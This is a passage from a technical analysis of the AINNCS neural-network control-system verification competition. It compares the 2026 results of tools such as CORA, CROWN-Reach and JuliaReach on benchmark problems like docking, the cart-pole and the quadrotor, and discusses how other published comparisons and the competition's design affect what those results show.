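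NNV's developers attribute all its "unknown" results to the conservativeness of their approach. In seven editions, NNV never verified the unicycle, attitude control or the quadrotor.

NNV did not compete in 2026, although its developers' university again led the report. Sasaki and colleagues mention it only as an earlier participant and do not explain its absence when they introduce that year's tools. The 2026 VNN-COMP report still describes NNV, so its developers had not abandoned it.

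## The 2026 results, problem by problem

In 2026 the organisers kept all twelve problems and the same server. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach returned. The table shows the results for all 23 instances. A dash means no result, and "smaller set" means that the tool proved the specification only for part of the initial set. The VerticalCAS verdicts are for a pilot who always makes the middle choice or always makes the worst one.

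| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified; 3.2 s | verified; 2.9 s | verified; 0.5 s | verified; 0.12 s |
| TORA, ReLU | verified; 9.0 s | verified; 2.9 s | verified; 66 s | – |
| TORA, sigmoid | verified; 4.7 s | verified; 7.1 s | verified; 0.15 s | verified; 0.04 s |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | verified; 2.4 s | verified; 5.9 s | verified; 0.12 s | verified; 0.04 s |
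| Unicycle | verified; 8.0 s | verified; 10.5 s | verified; 7.1 s | – |
| VerticalCAS, middle, −19.5 | verified; 0.22 s | verified; 0.28 s | verified; 0.022 s | – |
| VerticalCAS, middle, −22.5 | verified; 0.13 s | verified; 0.39 s | verified; 0.001 s | – |
| VerticalCAS, middle, −25.5 | falsified; 0.07 s | falsified; 0.03 s | falsified; 0.0003 s | – |
| VerticalCAS, middle, −28.5 | falsified; 0.06 s | falsified; 0.03 s | falsified; 0.0003 s | – |
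| VerticalCAS, worst, −19.5 | verified; 0.12 s | verified; 0.27 s | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst, −22.5 | falsified; 0.06 s | falsified; 0.20 s | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst, −25.5 | falsified; 0.04 s | falsified; 0.03 s | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst, −28.5 | falsified; 0.03 s | falsified; 0.04 s | – | – |
| Single pendulum | verified; 4.1 s | verified; 0.6 s | verified; 4.1 s | falsified; 0.03 s |
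| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown; 5.6 s | verified; 67 s | verified; 825 s | – |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified; 5.6 s | falsified; 1.2 s | falsified; 0.4 s | – |
| Airplane | falsified; 6.8 s | falsified; 6.1 s | falsified; 1.9 s | – |
| Attitude control | verified; 5.2 s | verified; 3.2 s | verified; 7.2 s | contradictory; 0.9 s |
| Quadrotor | verified; 33 s | verified; 3,466 s | smaller set; 9.5 s | – |
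| Docking | unknown; 95 s | – | smaller set; 7.5 s | – |
| Navigation, standard | verified; 412 s | verified; 135 s | not verified | – |
| Navigation, robust | verified; 2.3 s | verified; 22 s | verified; 7.6 s | verified; 33 s |
| Cart-pole | smaller set; 227 s | unknown; 6.5 s | – | – |

On the full initial sets, CROWN-Reach settled 21 instances, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15. The tables of Sasaki and colleagues show 21 ticks for CORA, but one has an asterisk and is left out of the count here because CORA's developers used it to mark a partial proof for the cart-pole. JuliaReach's developers marked their partial proofs for the quadrotor and docking as unknown.

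Only docking and the cart-pole have no verdict. At least two of the three sample-and-hold tools settled each of the other 21 instances, all three settled 14 of them, and their verdicts never conflicted.

Excluding immrax, JuliaReach was fastest on ten of these instances, CROWN-Reach on six and CORA on five. Most runs took less than ten seconds, and a few hard problems accounted for nearly all the computing time. The quadrotor took 93 percent of CROWN-Reach's total, the less robust double pendulum took 88 percent of JuliaReach's, and the standard navigation controller took half of CORA's.

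### The most expensive proofs

CORA verified the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach. CROWN-Reach's developers divided the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 pieces. If these factors follow the order of the variables, the developers split the range of each position coordinate into eight and the range of one velocity into two, and did not split the ranges of the other two velocities.

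Judging by this choice, CROWN-Reach probably loses precision in its linear bounds on the network rather than in Flow\*'s analysis of the plant. The specification restricts only the altitude, and the north and east positions don't appear on the right-hand side of any of the plant's equations. They can affect the altitude only through the network, which takes them as inputs. Cutting each position into eight parts multiplies the number of pieces by 64, which is worthwhile only if it tightens the bounds on the network.

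The pieces were also slow to analyse. If CROWN-Reach kept all 64 cores busy, each piece took about 217 seconds of processor time, more than six times as long as CORA needed for the whole problem. CORA's developers don't report any splitting for this problem.

The order is reversed on the less robust double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 825. CORA returned "unknown". CROWN-Reach's developers divided the initial set mostly along the two angles (5 × 5 × 3 × 3 pieces), while JuliaReach's divided it mostly along the angular velocities (2 × 2 × 3 × 6). As with TORA, JuliaReach would be faster than CROWN-Reach if it analysed its pieces in parallel, since 64 cores could finish them in two rounds of about 11.5 seconds each.

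CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, part of which it spent on random simulations. Its developers mention splitting the set for the standard navigation controller but not for this problem. Both successful tools had to split, so CORA may have failed only because the undivided set is too large. Its result is therefore weak evidence that its method can't solve the problem.

### Spacecraft docking

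In the docking problem, an active spacecraft moves towards a passive one. The variables sx and sy give its position relative to the passive spacecraft, and the equations of motion are

sx″ = 3n²sx + 2n sy′ + ux/m,

sy″ = −2n sx′ + uy/m.

The mass m is 12 kg. The passive spacecraft travels round its orbit at n = 0.001027 radians per second, so one orbit takes about 102 minutes. The terms with n appear because the coordinate frame turns with the orbit. They are small, so over 40 seconds the spacecraft moves almost in a straight line unless it fires its thrusters. A network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons sets the thrusts ux and uy once per second. The organisers trained it by reinforcement learning.

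For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

√(sx′² + sy′²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(sx² + sy²).

The starting coordinates range from 70 to 106, with velocities of up to 0.28 in either direction. The start closest to the speed limit is still the corner where both coordinates are 70, with a speed of 0.396 and a limit of 0.403.

If the spacecraft starts in this corner and heads straight for its target with its thrusters off, the speed limit falls faster than its speed does, and it breaks the limit after about 11 seconds. The controller therefore has to brake, but a force of about 0.008 newtons is enough to preserve the margin (taking the distances to be in metres). The task is harder for a tool, because its bounds on the thrust must be tight enough to rule out a push of 0.09 newtons in the direction of motion during the first second, which would use up the whole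 margin.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. But in the same report, CORA's developers attribute it to their reachable set exploding. The specification can't cause that, because CORA computes the set before comparing it with the speed limit.

The sx axis in CORA's plot runs from −50 to 200, presumably because the computed set spreads that far, but a spacecraft that obeys the speed limit stays between about 50 and 127. To get from 70 to −50 in 40 seconds, a spacecraft would have to average 3 metres per second, more than seven times the limit in the corner. With a set this large, CORA would also have failed to prove a simple linear limit on each velocity.

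The plant is unlikely to cause the explosion, because its equations are linear. While the thrust is constant, the state after one second is a fixed matrix times the old state plus another fixed matrix times the thrust, which a tool can compute exactly apart from rounding. The excess must come mainly from the bounds on the network and from the simplifications that keep the sets manageable.

Small errors in the thrust add up. If a tool knows the thrust along one axis only to within ±0.1 newtons and treats this error as new in every period, the range of velocities widens by ±0.33 in 40 seconds and the range of positions by ±6.7, unless something counteracts the growth. The extra velocity is almost as large as the speed limit.

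JuliaReach's partial proof also suggests that the nonlinear formula is not the main obstacle, since the tool can evidently handle it when the margin is large enough. Its developers verified the same formula for all starting positions, but only for starting velocities between −0.14 and 0.14. The starting speed is then at most 0.198, so the margin is at least 0.205. On the full initial set, the margin can be as small as 0.007.

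The formula can still cause trouble for a tool that keeps only the ranges of speed and distance, because the tool has to compare the highest speed in the set with the limit at the smallest distance. At time zero this check passes, since 0.396 is below 0.403. But if a controller brakes approaching spacecraft just enough to obey the limit and lets departing ones coast, then after 20 seconds the departing ones still move at about 0.396, while the limit for the nearest approaching one has fallen to about 0.387. The check then fails even though every spacecraft obeys its own limit. Splitting the initial set by direction of motion would remove most of this problem, so it is a much smaller obstacle than the explosion.

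The controller could also violate the specification. JuliaReach's developers write that simulations indicate the controller is correct, but random simulations rarely test the tight corner. Only about one starting state in 100,000 is within 0.02 of the speed limit, so a few thousand random runs would probably miss all such states unless the developers deliberately included the corners.

Results for other docking controllers are a further reason for caution. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trained networks of various sizes for a spacecraft docking task and simulated each on 4,000 random runs. Even small networks learned to dock reliably, but safety was harder to achieve and was not robust even with large networks. Those spacecraft started at rest and within 10 units of the target along each axis, so the result doesn't apply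 directly to the competition's controller.

### Docking outside the competition

Other researchers have used the docking problem, but they changed the starting states, the controller or the model of time. *POLAR-Express* has a version in which both coordinates start between 24 and 26 and both velocities start at exactly −0.1378. The starting speed is therefore 0.195 and the limit at least 0.270, which leaves a margin of 28 percent instead of 2. But the run is longer, with 120 control steps instead of 40. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) analysed the competition's own network from four different initial sets. Three years later, Sasaki and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved.

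A tool doesn't have to bound a network if the controller has a simpler form. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that divide the state space into boxes and apply one fixed action in each. Every state in a box therefore has the same known control, which removes the main source of excess in the docking problem.

Their method, ReachECO, also changes the controller when the analysis fails. It looks for a different action to take in the box from which the computed set becomes unsafe. If no action helps, the mistake happened earlier, so ReachECO goes back one control step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. This suits docking, where a spacecraft that brakes too late can't avoid breaking the limit. Kresse and colleagues repaired docking controllers this way, which shows how to build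 a verifiable controller for this spacecraft. Their proofs apply only to the repaired controllers, so whether the competition's network is safe remains open.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) also keeps the spacecraft but replaces the controller with a standard linear controller plus a neural network that adds a correction. It examines how strongly thrust disturbances affect the motion, not whether the spacecraft obeys the speed limit.

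*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that might offer a more direct way to tackle the competition's instance. CLIPPER treats the network and the plant over all time steps as one large computation and passes linear bounds through it, which preserves the links between variables from one step to the next. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or split on whether a neuron is active. The other tools' developers mostly split only the initial set.

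But CLIPPER works in discrete time with Euler steps, so a proof would not apply to the continuous-time instance. The discrete and continuous versions should differ much less than they do for TORA, because the docking equations are linear and the orbital terms change the motion slowly.

### The cart-pole

The cart-pole problem dates from 2024 and differs from the one in the first edition, in which the controller could only push with full force to the left or right. Here the network's output f can vary continuously. The variables x₁ and x₂ are the cart's position and velocity, and x₃ and x₄ are the pole's angle from upright and its angular velocity. With the organisers' values for mass, length, friction and gravity, the equations become approximately

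x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = 2f,

x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = 30.6 sin x₃ − 6.25 f cos x₃ − 0.2 x₄.

The network reads the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle, so a tool has to enclose two more nonlinear functions before the first layer. The position and the angle start between −0.1 and 0.1, and both velocities start between −0.05 and 0.05. From 8 to 10 seconds, the position, the angle and the angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001 (less than 0.06 degrees for the angle).

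Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps are the cause. There is one every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500, and no other problem has more than 50.

That can only be part of the explanation. CORA's proof for a smaller initial set passes through all 500 steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't make a proof impossible. More frequent control increases the excess that a tool adds at every reading however little time has passed, for example when it converts one kind of set into another. It doesn't increase the excess that comes from bounds on f that are too wide by a fixed amount. The resulting error in the velocities grows with the time for which the control acts, so halving the control period doubles the number of errors but halves the size of each, and the total stays the same.

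Without control, the cart-pole is also much less stable than the single pendulum. A small tilt of the pole doubles about every 0.13 seconds, or 78 times in ten seconds. For the single pendulum near upright, a tilt doubles about every half second, and the run lasts only one second. The cart-pole's controller can prevent this growth, but a tool can only show that it does so by keeping track of how f depends on the state. If the tool loses part of this dependence, the result is extra uncertainty, which the plant then magnifies.

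The goal adds to the difficulty because the computed ranges of position and angle have to shrink by a factor of 100, from 0.2 to at most 0.002. For the quadrotor's altitude, a factor of 7 is enough. The bounds on the network must also be very tight near the end. An error of 0.008 in f changes the angular velocity by 0.001 in a single control period, which alone can push the computed set out of the goal.

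CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after 6.5 seconds. Its developers don't report splitting the initial set, although they let the tool run for almost an hour on the quadrotor. JuliaReach's developers submitted no result. GoTube's 2024 verdict, which has 90 percent confidence, is still the only one for the full initial set. It suggests that the controller meets the specification and that the sound tools are not yet precise enough to prove it.

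### What the partial proofs cover

Three of the 2026 results are proofs for smaller initial sets.

| Problem | Tool | Starting range compared with the full one | Share of the full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | CORA | 40 percent in each of four variables | 2.6 percent |
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | 1 percent in each of six variables | 10⁻¹² |
| Docking | JuliaReach | full range for both positions, half for both velocities | 25 percent |

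The volumes are easy to misread because they depend strongly on the number of variables. For the cart-pole, with four variables, 40 percent of each range is only 2.56 percent of the initial set's volume (0.4⁴ = 0.0256). With six variables, as for the quadrotor, it would be 0.4 percent.

A more practical measure is the number of sets of the proven size needed to cover the full set. For the cart-pole, 81 would be enough, with three along each of the four variables. If each took as long as CORA's proof, verifying them all would take about five hours on the competition server, or less if CORA ran several at once. A full proof may therefore be feasible, although the outer sets may be harder to verify than the central one because the cart and pole start further from their goal there.

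For the quadrotor, JuliaReach would need 10¹² pieces, which at 9.5 seconds each would take about 300,000 years, or almost 5,000 years on 64 cores. It would need tighter sets, not a larger computer, so that it could start from larger pieces. CORA and CROWN-Reach show that this is possible.

JuliaReach's docking proof covers only slow spacecraft, and the remaining 75 percent of the volume includes all the difficult cases. Docking still looks like the easiest of the three by size, because four sets of the proven size would cover the full one and JuliaReach would analyse them in about 30 seconds. But each of the four would include a corner where the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396 with a limit of 0.403, and a tool would have to divide the region around these corners much more finely.

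A partial proof can still be useful to an engineer who can choose the starting conditions. JuliaReach's docking result, for instance, would justify handing control to the network only once both velocities are below 0.14. For the quadrotor, every position and velocity would have to be within 0.004 of its planned value, which few real aircraft could achieve.

### Changes since 2025

Sasaki and colleagues call the verdicts "essentially unchanged" from the previous year. All four returning tools reached the same verdicts as in 2025. NNV's absence left none of its 15 instances unsettled, because other tools had settled them all in 2025.

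The main change is JuliaReach's speed.

| Instance | JuliaReach, 2025 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Unicycle | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Airplane | 4.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Attitude control | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, robust | 5.2 s | 7.6 s |
| Docking, smaller set | 4.5 s | 7.5 s |

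The 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues and the 2026 report give the same settings and the same numbers of pieces for all these problems, and the server had the same processor and memory. The changes in time therefore come almost entirely from the software, including JuliaReach's reworked libraries. The reports mention only the speed-ups, but three problems took longer, docking by two thirds.

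CROWN-Reach's times show roughly how much times vary without any deliberate change, since its developers describe the same method and splits in both years. Its times for runs of more than 20 seconds changed by less than 8 percent. Shorter runs varied more, and the time for TORA's sigmoid controller rose by a third, from 5.3 to 7.1 seconds. JuliaReach's speed-ups by factors of two to three and a half are well outside this range, but the slowdown on attitude control is not.

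CORA's times also stayed similar, except on the airplane problem, which took 6.8 seconds instead of 2.7. immrax took about twice as long as in 2025 on most of its problems, but nearly all its times are still below a second, where small differences in start-up time can have a large effect.

Sound tools have settled the same 21 instances three years in a row. Sasaki and colleagues kept the problems unchanged because several remain open and because a stable set lets readers follow the tools' progress. They suggest larger networks, more complex plants and more demanding specifications for the future.

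## Other published comparisons on the same problems

In the competition, each team chooses the settings for its own tool. In most other published comparisons, one team runs all the tools, usually to test one it developed. If both kinds of comparison give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on who chose the settings.

### POLAR-Express and six other tools

POLAR's developers last competed in 2022. In *POLAR-Express*, they compared the tool's next version with CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, Verisig 2.0, RINO and a baseline they built from α,β-CROWN and Flow\*. They ran everything on one six-core computer and set no time limit. Verisig 2.0 spent five hours on the first control step of the quadrotor problem before it failed.

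They also tuned every tool for each problem, aiming for sets of similar size so that only the running times would differ. If a tool couldn't solve a problem, they reported its result with the best settings they found.

The main results cover 29 combinations of plant and controller. POLAR-Express settled all 29, CORA 25, JuliaReach 18, the baseline 2 and NNV none. Four of the 29 match competition problems in their starting sets, goals and network sizes. The table compares the results for these four with the 2022 results from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues and with each tool's latest competition entry (2025 for NNV, 2026 for the others).

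| Problem | Tool | Run by POLAR's developers | Run by its own developers, 2022 | Latest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, sigmoid | CORA | verified; 2.7 s | verified; 11 s | verified; 4.7 s |
| | JuliaReach | verified; 19.5 s | verified; 7 s | verified; 0.15 s |
| | NNV | unknown; 9.9 s | not verified | verified; 118 s |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | CORA | verified; 5.1 s | verified; 12 s | verified; 2.4 s |
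| | JuliaReach | verified; 19.6 s | verified; 2 s | verified; 0.12 s |
| | NNV | unknown; 5.9 s | verified; 77 min | verified; 64 s |
| Attitude control | CORA | verified; 1.9 s | verified; 1.6 s | verified; 5.2 s |
| | JuliaReach | verified; 19.9 s | verified; 3 s | verified; 7.2 s |
| | NNV | unknown; 358 s | not verified | unknown |
| Quadrotor | CORA | unknown; 2,219 s | verified; 66 min | verified; 33 s |
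| | JuliaReach | unknown; 61 s | smaller set only | smaller set only |
| | NNV | unknown; 326 s | not verified | unknown |

POLAR-Express took 0.5 and 0.3 seconds for the two TORA controllers, 8.6 for attitude control and 529 for the quadrotor.

The settings explain at least one of the differences. NNV's developers verified TORA's ReLU/tanh controller by splitting the initial set into 768 pieces, which took about six seconds each. POLAR's developers ran NNV on the same problem and got "unknown" after 5.9 seconds, so they probably analysed the initial set without splitting it. Their result does not show that NNV could not solve the problem.

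JuliaReach's times differ because the two teams timed different runs. By default, JuliaReach performs each computation twice and reports the time of the second run. POLAR's developers considered this unfair to the other tools and reported the time of the first run, which was between 16 and 21 seconds on every problem with two to four state variables, however simple. POLAR's developers attribute most of this time to memory allocation, but compilation probably contributed too. An engineer who checks one controller has to wait for the first run, but if they check a hundred versions in a row, most of the runs will take about as long as the second.

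POLAR's developers marked CORA's quadrotor result as "unknown" because the computed sets did not contain all the simulated trajectories. If they were right, CORA's analysis was not sound in that run. CORA's competition verdict agrees with those of POLAR and CROWN-Reach, but this doesn't show whether the sets were correct, because a tool can reach a correct verdict from a faulty set. POLAR's developers made a similar complaint about a smaller problem, where CORA's simulated trajectories also differed from those of the other tools. A simulation doesn't use CORA's set computations, so the more likely cause in that case is a mistake in translating the problem.

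The baseline used the same two components as CROWN-Reach, but it gave Flow\* only the range of the controls, while CROWN-Reach also passes on how the control depends on the state. The baseline returned "unknown" on attitude control after almost ten minutes, and a year later CROWN-Reach verified the problem in 3.3 seconds. The computers and settings also differed, but a gap this large is consistent with the 2022 competition, which had suggested that passing on this dependence helps.

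*POLAR-Express* attributes the differences in results to whether a tool expresses its sets as functions of the run's starting state. That explanation doesn't fit CORA, which the paper groups with the tools that compute only ranges. CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on attitude control and on an easier version of the docking problem (33.5 seconds against 45.5 on the latter). Verisig 2.0, which does use functions of the starting state, failed on both. CORA and POLAR-Express both keep track of how the control depends on the current state.

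### A guarantee without a time limit

The competition's cruise-control problem covers only five seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues still use that limit in 2026. A car that held its speed would meet the requirement, but if it started at the closest permitted distance, it would hit the braking lead car after about ten seconds.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, ask instead whether the car can ever crash, however long the trip. They begin with a control envelope, a rule that states which accelerations are safe in each situation. Let p be the distance between the cars, v the speed at which they approach each other and B the strongest possible braking. The car can still avoid a crash if

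p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B),

because v²/(2B) is the distance it needs to brake. The envelope permits an acceleration only if this condition will still hold at the next reading and the cars don't collide before then. If the condition holds at the start and the controller always picks a permitted acceleration, it holds at every later reading too, with no time limit.

Teuber and colleagues prove this once in differential dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs that contain differential equations. They then only have to check the network on its own, to see whether it chooses a permitted acceleration in every state that meets the condition. This check requires no passes through the control loop, so overestimation can't build up from one control period to the next. But it involves squared terms like v², which ordinary network verification tools don't accept, so the researchers enclose these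 terms between straight lines and check any remaining candidate violations exactly.

Their experiments use B = 100 and at most 0.1 seconds between readings. If the cars are 5 apart and approach each other at 25, the braking distance is 625/200 = 3.125, so the car can still stop in time. If it keeps its speed for the full 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 2.5 and a crash is unavoidable, so the envelope forbids coasting in this state. Teuber and colleagues found that one of their networks, with four layers of 64 ReLU neurons, makes a fatal mistake very close to this state. Their tool mapped all the regions in which the network chooses a forbidden acceleration. Analysing a cruise-control network took between 47 and 300 seconds.

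Neither this guarantee nor the competition's implies the other. In the competition, the lead car brakes, while Teuber and colleagues assume that it drives at constant speed. Their proof also applies only while the distance stays within 100 and the relative speed within 200. But it holds for every control period up to 0.1 seconds, whereas a competition proof holds for only one period. The single pendulum's two contrasting verdicts show why covering a range of periods can matter.

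Teuber and colleagues also compared their tool with closed-loop tools on cruise control. They found that the closed-loop tools are useful for proofs over a limited time, but their speed depends heavily on the plant and on the size of the initial set. None could provide a guarantee without a time limit for all the states from which a crash is avoidable. Teuber and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors.

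The formula for the braking distance shows why even a small error makes the proof fail. If p equals v²/(2B) exactly, full braking keeps them equal until the car stops, so the state stays on the boundary of the safe set. A closed-loop tool that starts from all the safe states has to show that they are still safe one period later, but any overestimate puts some of the computed states outside that boundary. Tighter sets reduce the overlap with the unsafe states but don't remove it.

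The drawback is that somebody must first find an envelope and prove it safe, which earlier researchers had already done for aircraft collision avoidance. Teuber and colleagues used that envelope to analyse VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 neurons, larger than the competition's, for an intruder in level flight. They left out the advisory "clear of conflict". Of the eight remaining networks, one for each previous advisory, they proved two safe, each in about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and mapping all their errors took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network.

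In one of the counterexamples, the network reverses earlier advice to climb, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. This is stronger evidence of danger than the competition's falsified cases, which consider only vertical distance, although it concerns different networks.

### CLIPPER and the discrete-time problems

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER, the tool that treats the whole run as one large computation, on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. They compared it with CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and two older tools that use mixed-integer programming, OVERTVerify (a successor to the 2020 entry OVERT) and OvertPoly (from their own group). All the tools ran on the same workstation and analysed the same Euler discretisation of each plant, with one step per control period.

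They chose settings for rival tools more carefully than most developers do. They checked every option against each tool's own competition scripts, found that they had been running CORA with general defaults, and reran it with settings for each problem. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so they had to change its source code.

CLIPPER handled 10 instances and CORA handled eight, but these counts include four instances with false specifications, for which a tool only had to compute a set. The table shows the other eight instances, with the 2026 competition results for comparison.

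| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA, Euler version | CORA, competition | CROWN-Reach, Euler version | CROWN-Reach, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 s | 60 s | 3.2 s | no proof | 2.9 s |
| TORA, ReLU | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 9.0 s | no proof | 2.9 s |
| Unicycle | 79 s | 13 s | 8.0 s | no proof | 10.5 s |
| Attitude control | 3.5 s | no proof | 5.2 s | 2.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | no proof | no proof | 33 s | no proof | 3,466 s |
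| Docking | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof | no result |
| Navigation, standard | 865 s | 265 s | 412 s | no proof | 135 s |
| Navigation, robust | 106 s | 7.4 s | 2.3 s | no proof | 22 s |

CLIPPER verified six of the eight and CORA verified five. CLIPPER was much faster on cruise control, but CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation controllers. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER was slower on these because it stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit poorly when a vehicle turns.

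The paper attributes CORA's failure on attitude control to the number of state variables, since CORA's method needs more computation as that number grows. The competition results make this unlikely, because CORA has verified attitude control every year since 2022 and has also verified the quadrotor, which has twice as many variables. A better explanation could be the change to discrete time, or the settings that have no discrete counterpart. CROWN-Reach's results fell even further, from seven of these eight instances to one, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the changed code from that of the changed plants.

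The Euler steps also change some verification results. Akinwande and colleagues report that the specifications for the single pendulum and TORA's two smaller controllers are false in this version, although the competition's sample-and-hold tools proved all three.

The result for TORA's ReLU controller can't be right as described. The paper gives a step of one second, and with that step the cart leaves its safe range whatever the controller does. The paper nevertheless lists this instance as "verified" by CLIPPER and four other tools. The step actually used was probably shorter, as with VenMAS's proof in 2020. If so, the verdicts may be correct, but for a different system from the one described.

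CLIPPER splits on whichever neuron or state variable seems likely to tighten the bounds most, but on these problems it never split on a neuron. In CLIPPER's first pass on the unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons could be either active or inactive, so nearly all the error came from the plant. Sherlock's developers found in 2019 that analyzing the plant took almost all the computing time on this problem.

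### The supplied networks

A comparison can also depend on which networks the organisers supplied. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), which introduces OvertPoly, tests this by training new controllers for TORA and the unicycle. The new networks of the original size took much less time to verify than the competition's, and TORA became trivial. The original TORA network seems to be unusually hard for these two tools to verify, which may partly explain why JuliaReach used 240 pieces for it.

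The paper also varies the number of neurons. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify did best on the medium-sized networks and worse on those with half or twice as many neurons, so size alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same three sizes for TORA, the unicycle and attitude control. Its networks imitate a conventional controller and differ from the competition's, so the running times aren't comparable.

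### Which results hold up

The rankings depend most on who ran the tools. CORA, POLAR, POLAR-Express and CLIPPER each came first in a comparison by their own developers, who know their own tool best and are more likely to publish a comparison if it comes first. Running times also differ between papers. *POLAR-Express* reports 1,980 seconds for Verisig 2.0 on the tanh cruise controller, which is between the two times published earlier.

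When a tool fails in tests run by developers of a rival tool, the failure is weak evidence that the tool can't solve the problem, as NNV's results on TORA show. Proofs are more reliable, because poor settings can't make a sound tool prove something false. *POLAR-Express* covers four of the competition's problems, and every proof it reports on them agrees with the competition's verdicts.

Akinwande and colleagues also found a difference between the two navigation controllers, although they had no part in training them and used a new tool and a different model of time. The standard controller took eight times as long as the robust one with CLIPPER, and 36 times as long with CORA. Docking also remained unsolved, because none of the four tools that support the problem could prove the specification for the full initial set.

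## What competition results can and cannot show

### Who chooses the problems

The competing teams agree on the problems among themselves, and most of the problems come from their own research. The cruise-control equations are from a paper by NNV's developers, and TORA and the unicycle are from the paper on Sherlock. Chelsea Sidrane, who developed OVERT, and Amir Maleki wrote up the two pendulums and the airplane for the 2020 edition. CORA's developers invented the method used to train the robust navigation controller. These are seven of the twelve problems that Sasaki and colleagues list for 2026.

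The problems that teams proposed did not always suit their own tools. Sherlock's developers had solved theirs before the first edition, but OVERT had no result for the double pendulum or the airplane in 2020, and CORA failed on the standard navigation controller in 2024. The need for consensus probably affects the selection more than teams' interest in favoring their own tools, because a problem that hardly any tool can read is unlikely to be accepted. In all twelve problems, the controller takes at most twelve numbers as input, and none of the problems involves a camera.

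The organisers admit that their compromises may favour some tools, but note that the forum is open to anyone and the code is public. Outsiders can therefore check a tool's results on the chosen problems, but they can't tell from those results how it would do on others.

In VNN-COMP, the competition for networks without a plant, the teams vote on which problems to include. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a problem enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it and the extended track if at least one does. The organisers score both tracks, so a problem with only one vote still counts towards the results. AINNCS could adopt this rule without any technical work.

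The results also depend on which tools take part. Twelve tools have competed in AINNCS since 2019, six of them in only one edition. The 2026 tables don't show whether POLAR-Express or CLIPPER would have solved the docking problem on the competition's server, or how NNV would have done that year. Teams can also leave out single problems. JuliaReach's results have no entry for the cart-pole and CROWN-Reach's have none for docking, and neither team explains why. The tool may have failed, or the developers may not have tried. In VNN-COMP, a tool gets no points for a problem it skips, so the gap at least affects its total.

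### Settings for each problem

CORA's developers write that they "fine-tuned parameters for all benchmarks" in 2026. JuliaReach's developers set the error tolerance to 10⁻⁹ for the single pendulum and to 0.5 for docking. CROWN-Reach's developers left some initial sets whole and split others into up to 1,024 pieces.

This tuning doesn't weaken a proof, because a sound tool is sound with every setting. A controller that passes with carefully chosen settings meets its specification in the model. Tuning matters when a reader wants to know how the tool would do on a new problem. The tables give the time of the final run, but not how many runs failed before it or how long the developers spent looking for settings that work.

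The organisers have two answers to this. First, they don't rank the tools, so they avoid suggesting that the best-tuned tool is the best tool. But an engineer who has to choose a tool will compare the results anyway. Second, they say a stable set of problems lets readers follow progress from year to year. The comparison of 2025 with 2026 supports this, because JuliaReach got faster on several problems with the same settings, so the software must have improved. It also got faster between 2023 and 2024, but its developers had loosened its settings, and part of that gain may reflect what they had learned about these particular problems. The problems have now stayed the same for three editions, which makes it harder each year to tell whether a tool has improved or its developers have become more familiar with the problems.

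VNN-COMP's teams fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test cases. Some of its problems suit this because a script generates the cases. In one problem, from the company Collins Aerospace, networks predict how long an aircraft part will last, and a script with an adjustable random seed picks the inputs around which the tools must prove a property. The AINNCS organisers could similarly draw new initial sets for the existing plants and controllers after the teams have submitted their tools. They would not need to know in advance which specifications are true, since VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know either. The old instances could stay in the competition to show progress.

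A simple baseline tool, another idea from VNN-COMP, would help readers see which AINNCS problems are hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered and that came ninth of 13. It searches for a violation, then attempts a proof, first with CROWN's bounds and then with the optimised bounds of α-CROWN. If SuperSimple solves nearly every case of a problem, results on that problem no longer separate good tools from ordinary ones. AINNCS has no such baseline, although all three sample-and-hold tools settled 14 of the 23 instances in 2026, most of them within seconds.

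### Does anyone check a "verified"?

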